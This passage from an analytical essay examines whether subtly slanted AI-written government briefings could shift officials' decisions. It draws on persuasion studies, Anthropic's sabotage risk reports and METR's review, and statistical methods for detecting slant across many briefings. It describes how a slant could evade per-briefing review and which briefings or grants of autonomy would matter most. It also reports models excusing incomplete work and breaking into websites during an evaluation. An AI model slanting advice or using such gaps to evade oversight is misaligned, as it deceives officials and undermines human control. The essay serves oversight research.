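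The experiment was a crude test of slant because its favourable and unfavourable summaries made opposite claims about the same camera, whereas the two hospital briefings agree on every fact. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real summaries are usually more measured, and a subtler slant would presumably have a smaller effect. The participants also didn't spend any money.

### One-sided selection and sheer quantity

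The best evidence against alarm comes from Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. Each of its 1,510 participants faced ten decisions from a pool of 30, such as how much money to put into shares, how much to give to a stranger, or whether to support a policy that raised both incomes and prices. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or talked to a chatbot for a few minutes before deciding.

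Although the chatbot mostly supported people's inclinations, it brought their choices closer together. The gap between those who had leaned one way and those who had leaned the other shrank by 0.22 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely choices vary from person to person). Of the 249 researchers who answered a survey about the experiment, 82 per cent expected the chatbot to push people further apart. In tasks with a right answer, people also made smaller errors after talking to the chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann think that even a one-sided adviser mentions some things its listener had overlooked, and that this information outweighed the flattery.

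The same experiment also gives reasons to take one-sided selection seriously. With the more flattering chatbot, the gap between the two groups shrank by only 0.03 standard deviations, a change indistinguishable from zero. Raising the share of supportive considerations from 62 to 77 per cent had therefore cancelled most of the benefit. Across the 30 tasks, this share also predicted people's choices better than the chatbot's agreeableness did. Flattering language was the weakest predictor, although much of the worry about sycophancy concerns tone.

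The result also may not extend to other kinds of slant, because a flatterer mostly tells people what they have already thought of. A system with a fixed slant towards automation would tell enthusiasts little that was new, but it would give sceptics the considerations they were most likely to have neglected. If new considerations move people most, as Conlon and Schwardmann suggest, a fixed slant should work best on the people who disagree with it.

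*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this from a much larger set of experiments. It compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the studies of political opinion, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, talked to a persuader for a median of 14 minutes and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Of those who began by opposing the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with between 24 and 34 per cent for the various groups of human persuaders.

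The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and stood to win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, while the AI systems moved it by 13.9 points in the same study and the one that followed it. In a separate test, an AI system was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate part of a £1 bonus to charity.

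Hackenburg and colleagues then slowed the AI systems down and limited their messages to about the length of a debater's. The systems' advantage over the debaters, who had by then received extra coaching, disappeared. With these limits, the systems made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups of persuaders, human and AI, the number of claims correlated closely with how far opinion moved, and the number of accurate claims correlated less closely. Participants' sense that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to how much the persuader had got wrong.

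A one-page briefing has room for perhaps a dozen claims and includes no replies to its reader's objections, so it is more like the slowed-down system than the full-speed one. It also isn't written to win an argument, so a single briefing should have much less effect than these conversations did. But forty briefings a week contain several hundred claims and take up more of a minister's attention than any debater gets.

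Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which labeling a message as AI-written did not make it less persuasive. The US imagery agency that labels its machine-written products therefore shouldn't count on those labels to make readers harder to mislead.

AI systems also read briefings, as when an office uses one system to check or condense what another has written. Hu and colleagues found that true statements could lead AI systems to accept rumours that those statements did not establish. Twelve of the 14 models they tested accepted more than 65 per cent of the rumours, and the acceptance rate stayed above half after several systems had voted or another had reviewed the evidence. An AI reviewer that checks each sentence for accuracy might therefore miss a slant for much the same reason a person would.

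### Whether the shift lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with their participants. In the studies of political opinion, 2,782 people rated the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the effect of talking to an AI system had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a person from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. Participants who had been asked for donations got a new bonus about four and a half months later, and neither the AI system nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

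Sceptics can point out that about 85 per cent of the effect had disappeared. Hackenburg and colleagues reply that any effect after so many months is hard to explain if participants had merely been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. A lasting effect is also a lot to expect from one 14-minute conversation.

Other follow-ups are shorter and smaller. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that changes in moral judgement were still present 14 to 16 days later, but only 47 people took part in the follow-up. The researchers chose their sample size assuming a large effect, so the result is hard to rely on if the true effect is modest. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), 124 people discussed 20 moral dilemmas with one of two models, each programmed with a different moral outlook, and were tested again after two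 weeks. Neither study gave people any further exposure before the follow-up.

An office's readers get new briefings every day, so experiments with repeated exposure matter more. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged 300 times whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and after each judgement saw a biased AI system's answer. They changed their minds in about a third of the cases where the system disagreed, and working with it made their own judgements more biased. This shows many small nudges adding up, but people have little reason to defend their first answer when judging faces.

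*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk et al., 2025) describes trials with 3,534 people, some of whom used AI models built to seek a relationship with them. After four weeks, these users saw the AI more as a friend and less as a tool, and their beliefs about whether AI systems are conscious had shifted. Those beliefs are fairly close to the ones that matter when an overseer decides how far to trust an AI system. But the chatbot's manner caused these changes, not slanted information.

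Two more studies followed people over repeated sessions without testing political opinions. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) studied 1,400 adults, some of whom discussed personal problems with an AI system 12 times in three weeks. It focused mainly on participants' dealings with other people. Participants in *Tailored to you* (2026) rated a chatbot as more competent and more useful with each session, whichever version they used. If officials respond the same way, they may read a system's briefings less critically the longer they use it.

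None of these studies shows a slant in written information accumulating over months. That leaves the question to arithmetic, which can at least show what the answer depends on. Suppose each briefing moves a reader by d points, n briefings arrive each week, and a share r of the total shift survives from one week to the next. If the effects simply add up, the shift grows until forgetting balances the new briefings, and it levels off at

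nd / (1 − r).

If each briefing moves the minister by a hundredth of a point on a 100-point scale, and there are 40 briefings a week, nd is 0.4. If half of any shift fades within a week, r is 0.5 and the total never exceeds 0.8 points, which hardly matters. Hackenburg and colleagues measured a decline from 12.9 points to 1.9 over about ten months, which would correspond to a half-life of between three and four months if the fading was steady. At that rate, r is about 0.957 and the shift levels off at about 9 points, reaching about 8 by the end of the first year. That is slightly more than the debaters achieved.

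So the outcome could differ by a factor of more than ten depending on how fast people forget. One follow-up months later can't show how fast that happens, because opinion may have dropped back within days and then held steady. It is also uncertain whether small effects add up. The minister may learn nothing new from the five-hundredth briefing with the same lean, or she may come to trust its source more and be moved further. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which the effects of short campaigns faded and those of longer ones lasted, but the simulated people were language models too.

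If a single briefing had an effect of only a hundredth of a point, it would be hard to detect in an experiment. Even with nearly 19,000 conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues' comparisons between AI and human persuaders had margins of error of about 1.5 points, 150 times that size.

Fading would in any case come too late if the minister had already signed a contract the government couldn't get out of.

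### From volunteers to officials

A sceptic can accept these results and still doubt that slanted briefings would change what a government does. Most participants were members of the public, many recruited online and paid by the hour. They gave opinions on subjects they had no responsibility for, or chose bin bags for a hypothetical friend. An official knows the subject, has colleagues who will object and may have to defend the decision in public. The researchers also used strong biases, because weak ones might have had no measurable effect.

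Knowledge probably helps readers resist slant, but perhaps not very much. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI systems' lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among relatively well-informed people and 7.0 among those who knew less. These figures measure only that lead, not the AI systems' whole effect, and even well-informed volunteers are not specialist civil servants. Colleagues are a better safeguard, so long as they get their information from other sources. If they all read the same system's briefings, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

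The volunteers may even have been harder to persuade than officials in one respect. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) argues that a few interactions are unlikely to change people's minds on questions where they already hold strong views. Many of the volunteers wrote or talked about such questions, including the death penalty. Ministers have strong views about some things too, but few take office with a settled opinion on subjects like automated letters to benefit claimants, where the briefing may supply most of what they think.

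None of the participants in these experiments were officials reading briefings as part of their job, and none of the researchers measured an official decision. To fill this gap, researchers could give two groups of officials several months of accurate briefings with opposite slants, then compare their decisions. No government should agree to this with real decisions, since it would mean deliberately misleading its own staff. Retired officials could take part in a realistic simulation instead, although they would know that their decisions had no real consequences.

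## Whether slanted briefings fit the diffuse pattern

A year of slightly slanted briefings looks like a diffuse failure, but the comparison depends on four premises:

1. **Changing an overseer's view takes many briefings.** If one were enough, the failure would be concentrated.
2. **One slanted briefing proves little about the system that wrote it.** If it proved a lot, a reviewer could check briefings one at a time, as an auditor checks expense claims.
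3. **The small effects add up.** If they didn't, the slant would do no serious harm.
4. **People can undo the damage once they notice the slant.** If they couldn't, correcting the system afterwards, as Christiano's low-stakes setting allows, would come too late.

Whether a false premise makes the threat more or less serious depends on which premise is false. The threat would be less serious if overseers could catch the system from a single briefing or if the effects never added up, and more serious if one briefing could settle a matter or if the damage were permanent.

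### How many briefings it takes

Anthropic's risk reports assess something very close to slanted briefings. In a pilot report on its model Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) listed "decision sabotage within major governments" as one of nine pathways by which a model could help cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), which focuses on the later Claude Opus 4.6, describes the pathway in more detail. A model with the chance to shape "the information and ideas that reach important decision-makers" uses it to push government actions in a direction that suits the model or lets it do more. Anthropic believes most of the sabotage risk outside AI companies lies in governments.

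The February report rates each of eight pathways for frequency, meaning how often the model would have to misbehave, and complexity, meaning how difficult the hardest single action would be. It also rates the reasons for thinking that the harm won't happen. Four of the eight show the pattern:

| Pathway | Frequency | Complexity | Model has no such tendency | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing safety research badly on purpose, a little at a time | High | Low | Strong reason | Weak reason |
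| Decision sabotage in major governments | High | Moderate | Strong reason | Weak reason |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Low | High | Moderate reason | Moderate reason |
| Copying itself to outside computers | Low | High | Moderate reason | Moderate reason |

Only the first two have a high frequency rating, so Anthropic's staff evidently see government briefings as a diffuse problem. They expect that a model would have to choose strategically what to show decision-makers and their advisers over many interactions, without being obvious about it. This supports the premise, though only as a judgement rather than a measurement.

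The high frequency rating also makes the pathway look safer. Anthropic argues that the more often a model would have to misbehave in independent contexts, the more likely tests would have revealed a consistent tendency to do so. Its tests of Opus 4.6 found no such tendency, and it considers this "largely sufficient to rule out risk" from decision sabotage. But for government settings, the evidence came from "a few very lightweight assessments". For Claude Gov, a variant for US national security customers, the only new evidence came from automated tests of behaviour. Anthropic also concedes that it can't fully rule out hidden behaviour planted by an adversary, partly because it sees little of how governments use its models.

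The argument about frequency seems weaker for a single office. The minister's briefings all come from one system, with the same instructions and the same few readers. A slanted system would have to misbehave often, but only in one kind of situation. A slant that appeared only when the system wrote about automation for the people who controlled it could be common in that office and rare in a developer's tests.

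Anthropic considers its other two reasons weaker. It rates governments' caution about new technology as a moderate reason, since officials who use a model sparingly give it few chances to influence them. It rates monitoring as a weak one, because it can't watch its customers' systems as closely as its own. It still thinks operators would have a fairly good chance of noticing harmful behaviour, for instance through "clumsy or inexplicable recommendations", but a briefing that an honest official could have written would not be clumsy or inexplicable.

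The assessment also assumes that no major government relies on a Claude model so heavily that the model could strongly influence high-stakes decisions. Anthropic says it would have to reconsider if it found credible evidence that a major government that uses Claude relied this heavily on any system based on a large language model, including another company's. The CIA's plan for AI assistants that help draft key judgments doesn't amount to such reliance yet, but it would be a step toward it.

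More recently, Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) described government employees and contractors who use Claude to automate work that once took teams of analysts. It quoted Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, as saying, "They're effectively automating parts of the job within the intel apparatus." This weakens the argument from governments' caution, at least for intelligence work, though it doesn't show that a model steered an important decision.

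### METR's review and the later reports

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's argument in *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). The review covers a standalone version of the sabotage assessment, which Anthropic describes as nearly identical to the one in the February report. METR agreed that the overall risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It only "mostly" agreed about the government pathway, where it found a significant problem with the reasoning, by which it meant one that adds real uncertainty without overturning the conclusion.

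This pathway depends heavily on Anthropic's tests of the model's tendencies. METR thought the tests weren't sensitive enough to give strong assurance, partly because a model may recognise an artificial scenario and behave differently in it. METR also knew of misbehaviour that the tests had missed. For example, Opus 4.6 often seemed to make excuses for incomplete work in its written reasoning, calling a problem "expected" or "unlikely to affect core functionality". METR gives no count of these excuses, and making them is very different from running a campaign to influence a government. But if the same habit carried over to a briefing on an automated service, the briefing would be slightly too favourable to the service.

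METR added that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is good evidence against concentrated failures but much weaker evidence against slanted briefings, which could go on for months without causing anything people would call an incident. METR's independence was also limited, since Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, though METR reports that the only change was to the wording of one minor point.

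Anthropic's next assessment, *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), covered Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that only a small group of outside customers could use. Because of this limited release, Anthropic considered only the six pathways that run through its own operations, which left out governments.

The government pathway returned in August, when the new report again had eight pathways, the last of them "Undermining decisions within major governments", according to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic also raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the increase to recent cybersecurity incidents, so the increase isn't evidence that government briefings had become more slanted. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported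 "very low", while thezvi was inclined to say "medium".

One of thezvi's objections, that Anthropic's case partly assumes it would have noticed serious misbehaviour, matters for briefings. During one evaluation, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and broke into real websites in three incidents, and Anthropic found out only when it later reviewed its records. A choice of opening sentence is much less conspicuous than a break-in. The August report also discloses that Anthropic's automated monitoring of its own staff's AI use leaves out some non-coding work, the category that includes briefings, although the company keeps records of most of what the monitoring leaves out.

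The scope of the reports has narrowed too. In February, Anthropic included "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations" among the possible causes of harm, but the April and August reports exclude honest mistakes. If a department told its system to keep briefings positive, the resulting slant would therefore probably fall outside the current assessment, although it would mislead the minister just as much.

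### When one briefing is enough

All these ratings describe a slow campaign, but the crisis briefing about the dam needed only one omission.

An ordinary briefing can also be decisive if its reader is already close to a decision. Suppose the minister will sign a contract for automated appeals if she thinks it at least 50 per cent likely to save money, and she currently puts the chance at 49 per cent. A note that raises her estimate by one point would lead her to sign. If she had started at 20 per cent, the same note would not have changed her decision. The number of slanted briefings it takes to change a decision therefore depends on the reader as well as the system, and one can be enough even if nothing about it looks unusual.

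Suppose 20 of the office's 2,000 briefings a year could each tip an important decision. The low-stakes premise would then be true of the other 1,980. The office can't identify all 20 in advance, but it usually knows when a briefing is going to a decision meeting. Officials could check those briefings against the source documents even if they have no time to check the rest.

### What one briefing proves

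The second premise is easier to defend. Suppose that a slanted system leans "for" in 60 per cent of its briefings and an honest one in 50 per cent. One "for" briefing then multiplies the odds that the system is slanted by

0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2.

A reviewer who began with a 10 per cent suspicion would end with about 11.8 per cent. An "against" briefing would multiply the odds by 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 and lower the suspicion to about 8.2 per cent, and neither result would justify doing anything.

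One of Anthropic's general arguments fits slanted briefings poorly. In its February report, Anthropic argues that detecting just a handful of unambiguous sabotage attempts could lead it to withdraw a model, modify it heavily or watch it much more closely. That is a good argument about stolen files or deliberate bugs, but a slanted system might write briefings for years without making one unambiguous attempt.

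Training also gives less protection here. Anthropic points out that much of its training uses tasks with checkable answers, such as coding, where a model that did badly on purpose would score lower. It expects some of this pressure to perform well to carry over to safety research. But the two versions of the benefit-appeals briefing would get the same score.

The premise can fail if the reviewer can see more than the briefing. Many AI systems write out their reasoning before they answer. If that reasoning included a plan to bury the caseworker's complaint so that the official would extend the visa tool, one briefing would be enough to justify suspending the system. Anthropic thinks it fairly likely that a model which regularly underperformed on purpose would reveal this in its reasoning. But it accepts that a model might write nothing revealing when the choice is simple, and choosing which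 of two true sentences to put first is very simple. An office should keep the written reasoning if it can, but should not treat the absence of a stated plan as proof of honesty.

### Whether the small effects add up

No experiment has yet followed readers through months of slanted briefings, so the third premise depends more on theory. The best theoretical objection, which comes from economics, is that the minister can allow for the slant if she knows how the system selects what goes into her briefings. She would discount good news about automation from a system slanted towards automation, much as she would discount the claims in a supplier's brochure.

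In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow make this precise with the example of a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict as often as possible. The judge initially thinks a defendant is 30 per cent likely to be guilty, and will convict if that rises to at least 50 per cent. The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to hold, but the judge knows how it works, and the prosecutor must report the result truthfully.

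Without an investigation, the judge would acquit everyone. A perfect investigation would lead to convictions in 30 per cent of cases. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and also three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, the results would be:

| | Incriminated | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty (30) | 30 | 0 |
| Innocent (70) | 30 | 40 |

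The judge knows that 30 of the 60 people with an incriminating result are guilty. That makes the chance of guilt exactly 50 per cent, so the judge convicts. The prosecutor wins 60 per cent of cases, even though everyone knows that only 30 per cent of defendants are guilty.

The judge's beliefs haven't moved on average, however. They rise to 50 per cent in six cases out of ten and fall to zero in the other four:

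0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%.

If a reader knows the adviser's policy and updates correctly, the expected change in their beliefs from each briefing is zero, whatever the policy is. The expected change over a long series of briefings is therefore also zero. A minister who reads this way might become more or less keen on automation during the year, but nobody could predict the direction from the system's slant. On these assumptions, the premise that small effects add up is false.

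But decisions can change even when average beliefs don't. The prosecutor's investigation led to twice as many convictions as a perfect one would have, yet it didn't make the judge's verdicts any more accurate. The judge was right in 70 cases out of 100 (30 correct convictions and 40 correct acquittals), the same number as if the judge had acquitted everyone. Similarly, a minister who knew exactly how her system was slanted could still approve far more automation than a fair account would support.

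The more serious difficulty is that the judge probably doesn't know how often the investigation incriminates innocent defendants. Suppose she wrongly believes that it incriminates only one in seven. She then expects 40 incriminating results in 100 cases, 30 of them correct, so she takes each one to mean a 75% chance of guilt. In fact, there are 60 incriminating results. Her average belief in guilt across the 100 cases is now 0.6 × 75% = 45%, up 15 points from 30%, in the direction the prosecutor wanted.

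With many briefings, mistakes like this can build up quickly. Suppose automated services are doing badly. The minister starts with an open mind, at 50 per cent. She trusts the system, and she expects an honest writer to lean "for" in 60 per cent of briefings if the services are doing well and in 40 per cent if they are doing badly. (This replaces the earlier assumption that honest briefings always split evenly.) Each "for" briefing multiplies her odds that the services are doing well by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and each "against" briefing divides them by 1.5. After one week of 40 briefings, her confidence would be:

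| Share of briefings that lean "for" | Her confidence that automated services are doing well |
|---|---|
| 40% (honest) | 4% |
| 45% | 16% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 84% |

The top and bottom rows differ by six briefings out of 40. These figures greatly exaggerate how fast a real minister would change her mind, because they treat every briefing as fresh evidence about a single question, and nobody reads that way. The direction of the change matters more than its speed, because if she is wrong about the system's policy, more briefings make her more confident of the wrong answer, even if she updates carefully.

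She could do better by allowing for a possible slant, but only up to a point. Suppose she gives it a 10 per cent chance, and knows that a slanted system would lean "for" 20 percentage points more often than an honest one. Over several months, 60 per cent of the briefings lean "for". This could come from an honest system if automated services were doing well, or from a slanted system if they were doing badly. More briefings can't help her tell which, because both explanations predict the same pattern. She still thinks the system is 90 per cent likely to be honest, and is therefore 90 per cent confident that the services are doing well.

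Kamenica and Gentzkow's result still holds in this example, but it is an average over all the systems she might have. If many ministers were in her position and the services did well in half of their offices, those with honest systems would end up 45 per cent confident on average, and those with slanted systems 95 per cent. Since nine offices in ten have honest systems, the overall average would still be 50 per cent, even though the ministers with slanted systems would be far too confident.

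The experiments with biased writing assistants suggest that most people don't make even this allowance, and that warnings don't help. Publishing a system's instructions would show readers some of its policy, but not a lean that came from training. To find out which explanation is true, the minister needs some evidence about automated services from outside the system.

### What people can undo

Suppose the office discovers in December that its briefings have leaned towards automation since the spring. It can correct the system within days and then give the minister fair briefings on the same subjects, although she may not remember which of her opinions came from the slanted ones. The influence on her should also fade with time, since most of the effect on political opinions in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments had gone five to ten months later. Beliefs are therefore fairly close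 to what the fourth premise requires.

The decisions that people made because of those beliefs are different:

- **Laws.** Parliament can repeal a law that lets an automated system decide benefit appeals, but it needs time to do so, and claimants who lost their appeals may already have lost their homes.
- **Contracts.** A department that has signed a ten-year contract may have to pay the supplier to leave. If it has also dismissed the staff who did the work before, it may have nobody to take the work back.
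- **Appointments.** A minister can stop believing that an enthusiast for automation was the best candidate to run an agency. The enthusiast may still have four years to serve, and will meanwhile appoint other people.
- **Grants of autonomy.** If the office has allowed the system to send out briefings without approval, it can withdraw the permission. But for as long as the permission lasts, fewer people check the briefings, and the office is less likely to find a reason to withdraw it.

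The last of these is especially important because it weakens the office's means of correction. It is also close to a concern of Anthropic's, which defines decision sabotage partly as influencing a government in ways that extend what the model can do. The remedies Anthropic lists, such as withdrawing the model, apply to the model and not to decisions the government has already made. Anthropic expects that people could reverse most of the harm from targeted research sabotage if they caught it reasonably quickly, but it makes no such claim about government decisions.

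How much permanent damage a slant does depends on how long people take to notice it. Suppose the office makes one decision every two months that would be very hard to reverse, and takes eight months to discover the slant. It will have made four such decisions by then. If the slant changes the outcome of one in ten, the chance that it has changed at least one is

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%.

If the office noticed in two months, the chance would be 10 per cent. The office may be slow to notice, because reviewers who read the briefings every day may come to see the slant as neutral.

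Governments can make the premise more accurate by making decisions easier to undo. A contract can include a right to leave after two years, a law can expire unless Parliament renews it, and a new permission for the system can begin as a three-month trial. These precautions have costs. For example, suppliers charge more for contracts that a customer can leave. The precautions also work only if someone reconsiders the decision when it comes up for renewal. If the same system writes the briefing for the renewal, the office may repeat its mistake.

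### When the analogy holds

The analogy holds for a set of briefings if no single one can settle a costly decision, reviewers have nothing more revealing than the text, and readers can't tell how the system selects what to include. The office must also be able to discover a slant before anyone makes a decision on the strength of it that can't be reversed. These conditions depend on the use of a briefing as well as its content, so one system can meet them in the morning and fail them in the afternoon:

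| Briefing | Does the diffuse model fit? |
|---|---|
| A weekly note on hospital waiting lists | Yes, as long as nobody is about to make a lasting decision about waiting lists |
| A series of notes on automated appeals, a year before a contract | Yes, if the office is likely to notice a slant before it signs |
| The final paper on that contract | No, because one paper can decide the matter and leaving the contract is expensive |
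| A crisis briefing on the dam | No, because one sentence can decide the matter within an hour |
| A note on whether the system should work without approval | No, because the decision would weaken later checks on the system |

In the minister's office, most of the 2,000 briefings would probably belong in the first two rows. A person needs to check the few in the other rows against the source documents before anyone acts on them. That person should not have to rely on the system's earlier briefings to judge what is missing.

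## Detecting a slant by judging many briefings together

Reviewers can check the few decisive briefings against their sources, but nobody has time to do that for the nearly 2,000 routine ones each year. With aggregate monitoring, a reviewer at least reads the routine briefings and marks each one "for" or "against", and the total may show a lean that no single mark could.

### How weak evidence adds up

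Suppose the system leans "for" in 55 per cent of its briefings, where an honest one would do so in 50 per cent. In a week of 40 briefings, the reviewer should expect 22 "for" marks instead of 20. But an honest system's weekly total would often differ from 20 by three or more through chance, so two extra marks could easily be luck. Over a year of 2,000 briefings, the expected total is 1,100 "for" marks instead of 1,000. Chance typically moves an honest system's yearly total by only about 22, so it would be very unlikely to produce 100 extra marks.

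The slant shows up in the end because its effect grows faster than the effect of luck. If the system leans "for" more often than an honest one by a share d (0.05 in this case), n briefings contain nd extra "for" marks on average. The typical size of the variation due to luck, its standard deviation, is only √n / 2 when each mark is like the toss of a coin. The ratio of the two is

nd ÷ (√n / 2) = 2d√n.

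How large this ratio has to be depends on which mistakes the office will accept. Suppose it wants no more than a 1 per cent chance of raising an alarm about an honest system. It must then set the alarm line 2.33 standard deviations above the honest average. Suppose it also wants a 90 per cent chance of catching a slanted system, which statisticians call 90 per cent power. The slanted system's average must then lie another 1.28 standard deviations above the line. So 2d√n must be about 3.61, which gives

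n ≈ 3.25 / d².

Because d is squared, a slant half as large takes four times as many briefings to detect. To detect a system that leans "for" 55 per cent of the time, the reviewer needs about 1,300 briefings and should raise the alarm if more than 692 of them lean "for". An honest system would average 650 such briefings and the slanted one 715.

| Share of briefings that lean "for" | Briefings to review | Time if the office reviews them all | Time if it reviews one in ten |
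|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 320 | 2 months | 19 months |
| 55% | 1,300 | 8 months | 6½ years |
| 52% | 8,100 | 4 years | 40 years |

An office that reviews one briefing in ten would probably replace the system before it detected even the middle slant. Reviewing every briefing is manageable because marking one doesn't require reading the documents behind it. At ten minutes each, a week's 40 briefings would take one official a little under seven hours, or about one working day. But even if the office reviews every briefing, eight months is long enough for it to make several decisions that would be hard to reverse.

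Offices could find a slant much sooner by pooling their marks. If ten offices used the same system at the same rate, they would have 1,300 marked briefings in just over three weeks, and 8,100 in about five months. Pooling works only if all ten offices get the same slant. A system that favoured automation only when it wrote for the people who controlled it might slant its briefings in one office but not in the other nine.

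The figures in the table are also optimistic, because they apply only to a reviewer who makes no mistakes. If she misjudges one briefing in five at random, a system that leans "for" 55 per cent of the time will appear to do so 53 per cent of the time. She then needs about 3,600 briefings, which would take nearly two years.

The formula also assumes that the marks are independent, which real marks wouldn't be. Ten briefings on the same rail dispute might all lean the same way because of one piece of news. If briefings come in groups of ten and the marks within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the office needs 1.9 times as many briefings (1 + 9 × 0.1), or almost 2,500 instead of 1,300.

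### Testing as the briefings arrive

Few reviewers would wait eight months before looking at the total. But if a reviewer looks early and applies the same 1 per cent test each time, every look adds another chance of a false alarm. After a year of weekly looks, the chance of at least one false alarm would be several times 1 per cent, and if she continued forever, one would be certain.

The statistician Abraham Wald devised a way round this during the Second World War. In his sequential test, the reviewer keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each "for" mark multiplies the score by 0.55 / 0.50 = 1.1, and each "against" mark multiplies it by 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9. The score is the probability of the whole record if the system leans "for" 55 per cent of the time, divided by its probability if the system is honest.

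To keep the same error rates as before, the reviewer raises the alarm when the score reaches 90 (0.90 / 0.01) and clears the system when the score falls to about 0.1 (0.10 / 0.99). She catches the slanted system after about 760 briefings on average, or less than five months instead of eight. She clears an honest system after about 440 on average. A run can last longer than the 1,300 briefings of the fixed test, but most end well before that.

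The test depends on the size of slant the reviewer chose to look for. If the system leans "for" in 52 per cent of its briefings, its record looks slightly more like an honest system's than like that of a system at 55 per cent, and she will clear it about four times in five. She should therefore say only that a cleared system doesn't lean as far as 55 per cent, since it may still have a smaller slant.

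Wald's test also ends with a verdict, but the office will go on using the system, and its developers may update it the following week. If the reviewer kept the score running, a year of honest briefings would push it so low that it would take about another year of slanted ones to bring it back to 1. In 1954 another statistician, E. S. Page, proposed a simple remedy for a similar problem, a factory process that goes wrong at an unknown date. Applied to briefings, the remedy is to never let the score fall below 1, so that past good behaviour can't hide a change. Statisticians call this method a cumulative sum because Page added logarithms instead of multiplying.

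A reviewer who runs such a test for long enough will have a false alarm eventually, so she chooses how often to accept one. These are approximate averages for a slant that starts suddenly and brings the share to 55 per cent:

| Average time between false alarms | Briefings from the start of the slant to the alarm | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 340 | 2 months |
| 10 years | 730 | a little over 4 months |
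| 100 years | 1,180 | 7 months |

Making false alarms ten times rarer requires only about 400 to 450 more briefings. One false alarm a year seems worth accepting to catch a slant five months sooner, if an alarm leads to nothing worse than a closer look at some files.

More recently, statisticians have developed "anytime-valid" methods, which let a reviewer check the results whenever she likes and stop for any reason. These methods can be thought of as bets. Suppose the reviewer begins with £1 and, before each briefing, stakes a tenth of her money at even odds that it will lean "for". Each "for" multiplies her money by 1.1 and each "against" by 0.9, so her money equals Wald's score. If the system is honest, the bets are fair and she can't expect to gain. In 1939 the mathematician Jean Ville proved that someone who makes fair bets without borrowing has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever holding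 100 times their starting money. So if she raises the alarm at £100, her risk of a false alarm is at most 1 per cent over the whole life of the system, however often she checks.

Against the system that leans "for" 55 per cent of the time, she would need a little over 900 briefings on average to reach £100. That is a longer wait than with Wald's test, but she never has to declare the system cleared. She can also split her £1 between large stakes, which would catch a big slant quickly, and small ones, which would catch a small slant eventually. If an honest writer would lean "for" 60 per cent of the time on a subject, she can set the odds to match, as long as she does so before she sees the mark.

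### What reviewers can score

Marking every briefing "for" or "against" throws away information, because a briefing that leans a long way counts the same as one that barely leans. Suppose the reviewer scores each briefing from 0 to 100 instead. With the same error rates, the number she needs is about

13 × (standard deviation of the scores ÷ average slant)².

If the slant is 2 points and the standard deviation is 20, she needs 1,300 briefings, as before. Halving the standard deviation would reduce that to 325, or about eight weeks' worth. Much of the variation in the scores probably comes from the subjects, since a note on a successful trial will lean one way and a note on a failed one the other. She can remove much of that variation by comparing each briefing with something else on the same subject.

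AI developers do a version of this when they test for political bias. Since February 2025, Anthropic has published such assessments of each of its models, using pairs of requests that cover the same topic from opposing political perspectives. If the model writes a full case for one side and a cursory one for the other, the difference can't come from the topic. Anthropic has since automated the test, and *Anthropic releases open-source political-bias eval with 1,350 tests* (Stephen's Lighthouse) reports that it covers 1,350 paired prompts across 150 topics. It measures how well a model engages with opposing views and how often it refuses to answer, according to *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (Axios, 2025).

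OpenAI published a similar measurement in October 2025. According to Particle's *OpenAI Says GPT-5 Cuts Political Bias by 30% in Internal Tests*, the company wrote about 500 prompts on about 100 topics, each framed from five ideological perspectives, and had a language model grade the answers for five kinds of bias. Its GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower for bias than the earlier GPT-4o and o3. One of the five kinds, asymmetric coverage, is close to slant in a briefing. The summary in the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* lists it among the three most common forms when bias appeared.

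The 30 per cent figure is OpenAI's assessment of its own product, and outside researchers have asked for independent replication. It also combines asymmetric coverage with different faults, such as refusing to answer, so it doesn't show how far the models' coverage leans. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* explains that OpenAI left out behaviour tied to web search because separate systems retrieve and select the sources. The figure therefore doesn't cover source selection, which is a large part of writing a briefing.

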